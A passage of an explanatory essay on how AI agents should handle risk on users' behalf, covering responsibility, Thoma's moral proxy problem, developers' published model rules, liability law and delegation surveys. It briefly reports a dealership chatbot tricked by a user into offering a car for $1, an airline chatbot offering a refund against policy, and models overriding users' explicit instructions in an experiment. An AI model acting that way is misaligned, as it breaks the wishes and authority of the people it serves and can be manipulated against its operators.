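Grace's responsibility does not fall steadily as the developer's control rises. She is more responsible when she chooses from a clear menu than when the agent uses a demographic profile, although the menu comes later in the list, because she saw what she was choosing. With the profile, the agent risked her money because other people of her age and income tend to take such risks.

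Pure deference also leaves the developer with more responsibility than it might seem. Even if Grace is as bold as the agent inferred, the developer still chose to sell an agent that would copy her. Clatterbuck and her co-authors distinguish two ways a developer could fail her, recklessness and negligence. A driver who knows his brakes are bad is reckless, while one who never has them checked is negligent. Similarly, a developer is reckless if it releases an agent after seeing it gamble wildly in tests, and negligent if it releases one without testing how it behaves in a crash.

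Some philosophers worry that nobody is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. Robert Sparrow argued that neither the developer nor the user fully controls such a system, and that blaming the system itself makes no sense. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour a reply by Sven Nyholm, who compares the case to that of an adult who gets a child to rob a bank. The adult is responsible, even though the child holds the gun, because the adult planned the robbery and could step in at any time. On this view, the people who direct and supervise an AI agent are responsible for what it does.

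People can supervise only if they have the time and information to step in. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, got a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that she believed was working. Federal investigators found that the probable cause was her being distracted by a phone, but they also criticized Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

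A developer could treat Grace the same way by asking her to approve a complicated trade seconds before the market closes. She would take the blame for the trade without any real chance to stop it. Clatterbuck and her co-authors warn that developers may be tempted to do this to escape legal liability. They think an approval counts only if the user had enough time and information to give it.

### Proxies, off-the-shelf tools and the investment menu

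Clatterbuck and colleagues expect most agents to follow one of two models, which build on their distinction between representatives and tools. A user controls a *proxy agent* by letting it learn her attitude to risk, and she can predict what it will do if she knows herself well and it has learned accurately. The developer sets the risk attitude of an *off-the-shelf tool*. Users control it by choosing among products, and predict what it will do from its past behavior.

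One example of an off-the-shelf tool is a menu of model portfolios from the investment firm Charles Schwab. The portfolios' returns are hypothetical and start in 1970.

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Cash | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Yearly return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

A Schwab customer can see that moving from the moderate to the aggressive portfolio would have earned another 0.6 percentage points a year but made the worst loss 12 points larger. The customer chooses a risk attitude, but Schwab's experts limit the range by offering no portfolio that is all shares or all bonds.

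Clatterbuck and her co-authors would like developers to offer AI travel agents in the same way, and to publish how often each agent's users missed flights and how long they waited in airports. American rules already require something similar of workplace retirement plans, which must show workers the returns on most funds over one, five and ten years, next to a market index and in a format that makes the funds easy to compare.

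A fixed agent can build up a record like this because it treats all its users alike. A proxy agent's results for bold users are of little help to a cautious newcomer. Its developer could instead publish how often the agent chose what its users would have chosen, with separate figures for cautious and bold users.

A menu also suits someone like Nadia, who keeps her savings in cash but wants a bolder manager. She could pick the aggressive portfolio, whereas a proxy trained on her past choices would leave her money in cash. But a menu has only a few options, and it works only if users understand the labels.

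### One user's gamble or the designer's thousands

An agent may also be acting for someone other than its user. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) calls the question of whom it acts for the *moral proxy problem*. A self-driving car could act for the driver it replaces, who would have faced a dangerous moment once or twice in a lifetime, or for the designer or regulator, who decides how thousands of cars will handle such moments. Thoma argues that the two cases call for different attitudes to risk.

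In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre has to send its team to one of two accidents. At the smaller one, the team is certain to save one person. At the larger one, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody, for an average of 1.5 people saved. Thoma expects that many human dispatchers would choose the smaller accident, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

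Suppose a designer must make 100 such choices at once. A centre that always chooses the smaller accident saves 100 people. One that always chooses the larger accident saves 150 on average, and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Caution now looks unreasonable, for the same reason that Owen would accept a hundred coin tosses after refusing one.

But the number of repetitions matters a great deal. Thoma also considers a version in which the team has only a 34% chance of saving the three, which still saves slightly more than one life on average. Over 100 choices, that gamble would save fewer people than the safe option about 46% of the time. A designer would need roughly 14,000 choices to be 95% sure that the gamble would save more people.

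In another example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200.

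Thoma concludes that agents standing in for users must be able to act cautiously, perhaps through settings that users can adjust, while agents standing in for designers should be risk-neutral. She adds that engineers usually build agents to achieve the highest average score on their goals, which implicitly adopts the designer's perspective.

The objection is that a designer looks at the total across users, but each user gets only one result. Suppose a hospital system must pick one treatment for 10,000 patients like the one with 20 years left. Treatment 1 gives them a total of 180,000 years of life. Treatment 2 will almost certainly give them more, about 182,000. But about 1,000 of them will have 2 years left instead of 18, and the extra years will go to other people. Owen wanted his hundred bets because he would keep the total himself. A cautious patient has no such reason to accept Treatment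 2, however many others face the same gamble. Thoma agrees that risk-averse users would not endorse the designer's choice, since it leaves their own odds and outcomes unchanged.

Pooling the risks can sometimes answer the objection. If 10,000 investors each took one of Owen's coin tosses and shared the proceeds equally, each would almost certainly gain about $25. An investment fund can arrange this for money, but it wouldn't work for years of life because people can't transfer them to one another.

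The objection is also weaker in the rescue example, where the risk falls on strangers. Suppose a resident knows that she may one day be among the four people the team could save, but doesn't know which accident she would be in. If the team always goes to the smaller accident, her chance of rescue is 1/4. If it always goes to the larger one, her chance is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The only possible outcomes for her are living and dying, so even a very cautious resident should prefer the larger chance. The designer's perspective therefore seems right when an agent divides danger among strangers, and the user's when only the user will gain or lose.

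The choice of perspective also affects who can fairly be blamed. If designers make cars as cautious as their owners and more people die overall, Thoma thinks it would be unfair to blame the designers for the total number of deaths. If they make rescue systems risk-neutral and a team saves nobody when it could have saved someone, it would be unfair to blame a local official who would have chosen differently. She sees this as a problem for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility.

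### When the risk falls on other people

A reckless driver's self-driving car is the clearest case for limits on copying users' risk attitudes. Drivers can reasonably differ in how cautious they are, but Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be unacceptable for a car to copy an owner who drives 30 miles per hour over the limit and cuts across lanes. The owner has authority over his own life, but not over the lives of other people on the road, who never agreed to the danger. A developer who refuses to build such a car is protecting them rather than deciding what is better for the owner.

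A cautious owner's car can also endanger other people. If she dreads being late, a car that copies her caution may speed to give her the best chance of arriving on time. Developers therefore can't protect other people just by refusing to copy owners who score high on a risk test, and have to limit what the car does.

Leaving the limits to owners or competing companies may not work. Thoma describes an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that each owner of a self-driving car may choose a selfish setting even if all owners would prefer that everyone chose a considerate one. A company that offered only cars with the considerate setting could then lose customers to one that didn't. A legal rule for all cars would remove that pressure, and even the owners could welcome it.

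Other harms are less visible. If bold agents start bidding for flats and concert tickets, prices may rise, and cautious people may have to take more risk to get anything. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare these people to careful drivers in Chicago, where traffic sometimes moves at 20 miles per hour over the limit and driving much more slowly is dangerous.

Many users may also share one model's attitude to risk. A nervous investor who sells her shares in a falling market hardly moves the price, but if a single model manages a million people's savings and sells whenever prices drop by 10%, its sales could push prices down further and set off more selling. Each of those users might have been happy with that policy when considering only their own savings. The gambles that the model's designer faces are correlated, so Thoma's argument for risk neutrality, which assumes they are independent, does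 not apply.

Agents that copied their users' risk attitudes accurately would preserve some variety, but the models that Feng and colleagues tested were far from accurate. Clatterbuck and her co-authors also worry about accountability. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but they have no such power over the few companies whose models may soon make decisions that millions of people now make separately.

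### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, instructs the company's models to honour users' requests unless they conflict with instructions from OpenAI or from the business that built the product. It lets users change as many of its rules as possible, to avoid being paternalistic. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help users "make their own best decisions", and respect for users' freedom is among the aims in the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*.

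This order of authority gives the businesses that use OpenAI's models a good deal of power over risk. A bank could tell its agent never to put more than half of a customer's savings into shares, and the agent would have to refuse a customer who asked for more. The context or the user's history can also override some of OpenAI's default rules without an explicit request. If caution were a default of this kind, a model might drop it after a few bold trades by the user.

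Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which guides the training of its general-purpose models. The document asks the company's model, Claude, to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do as the user asks. Dana's lawyer has much the same duty when Dana turns down the settlement. The reckless driver gets no such deference, because other people's safety is not within his purview.

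Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They do not rank flourishing above or below autonomy, but ask Claude to balance the two. They also consider excessive caution a real drawback, so a developer following their approach could not assume that leaving Grace's money in cash is safe.

Both companies' rules favour copying when a user has clearly said what she wants, but give less guidance when she has said nothing. Models may not follow these rules, however. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, both companies' models often went against users' instructions when these conflicted with the users' past choices.

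### Liability and duties of loyalty

Grace might want more than a company's promise, such as a legal duty of loyalty or care. The AI agent itself is unlikely to owe her either duty. American agency law generally treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, and a bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) reports that US states are drafting legislation to prohibit AI personhood. If the agent isn't a legal person, she can't sue it, and any duties have to fall on the people and companies behind it.

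Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a case in which a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a bereavement refund that its chatbot had offered a customer against the airline's policy. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. By contrast, a Chevrolet dealership did not have to honour its chatbot's offer of a new car for $1, which a user had tricked the chatbot into making.

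Recent laws deal mainly with liability for harm. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This removes a defense that Sparrow's argument might have given them. But the bill creates no duty of loyalty, and Grace would still have to show that someone had wronged her.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for injury, damage to property and some losses of data, but not for purely financial losses. A pedestrian hit by a defective self-driving car could therefore claim under the directive, but Grace could not use it to recover her $40,000.

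A user may have better protection if her agent comes from a brokerage, because a firm that recommends investments through software still owes its customers the duties that apply to human brokers. It is less clear what protection she would have if the agent is a general-purpose assistant whose maker has never registered as a broker or adviser.

A duty of loyalty would forbid a company to choose her agent's risk attitude for its own profit. A company that earns a fee on every trade, for example, has a reason to make its agents bold so that they trade often. A duty of care would require the company to test the agent and to warn her about losses it could foresee. Both duties would limit the reasons a developer could have for choosing a risk attitude, but neither would settle how much risk the agent should take for her.

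### What people want to hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. People wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15.0% of the answers, none of it in 16.0%, and part of it in the rest.

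People were most willing to hand over travel and communication to AI, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support. They were divided on personal finance, where 17.0% of answers favoured handing over everything and 18.7% favoured handing over nothing. On a five-point scale, respondents trusted an AI agent alone less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of a human and an AI (3.43).

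Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep some control, including the final decision. The written answers support this only in part. About 48% asked the AI to carry out the task and 66% asked it to help, with some asking for both, but only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override its work. The share who want that control may be higher, because the question didn't mention approval and people who wanted no AI involvement never saw the question. The respondents also had experience with AI and mostly liked it, so other Americans may want to hand over less.

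The survey did not ask about risk attitudes, and we can't tell from how much of a task people delegate whose attitude they want the agent to follow. Grace might hand over every trade and still expect the agent to be as cautious as she is. Someone else might insist on approving each trade but want the agent to suggest bolder ones than he would think of.

Sim and colleagues studied a much more serious decision. In four workshops, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained an AI to decide for them about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). They told it what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. For each, they made their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation and reasons.

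Participants accepted 65 of the 75 recommendations (87%), but in 9 of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, so the AI had matched their own choice only 56 times (75%). The AI's reasons may have helped them see what they really wanted, and one woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. They may also have deferred to a confident explanation. Sim and colleagues can't tell which happened, because they did not test whether people kept their new answers. If explanations can change people's minds this easily, the developer has some influence over the choice even when the agent is supposed to copy the user.

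The participants disagreed about how much power such an AI should have. Some wanted it only to help them think or to start difficult conversations with their parents. One woman would have trusted it more than her doctors, who she expected would attempt CPR regardless, and more than relatives who might want to keep her alive no matter what. Others wanted a person to witness or approve its decisions. One man said his trust would depend on who owned the AI and what conflicts of interest they had.

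Several participants also wanted to know more about the odds. One woman said she would accept CPR if she could expect to return to normal, but not if she would end up on a tube in intensive care until she died. She wanted the AI to tell her the chances of each. Another found a yes or no too crude, because his answer depended on conditions. An AI that recorded only their yes or no to each scenario would not have learned what chance of recovery they would accept.
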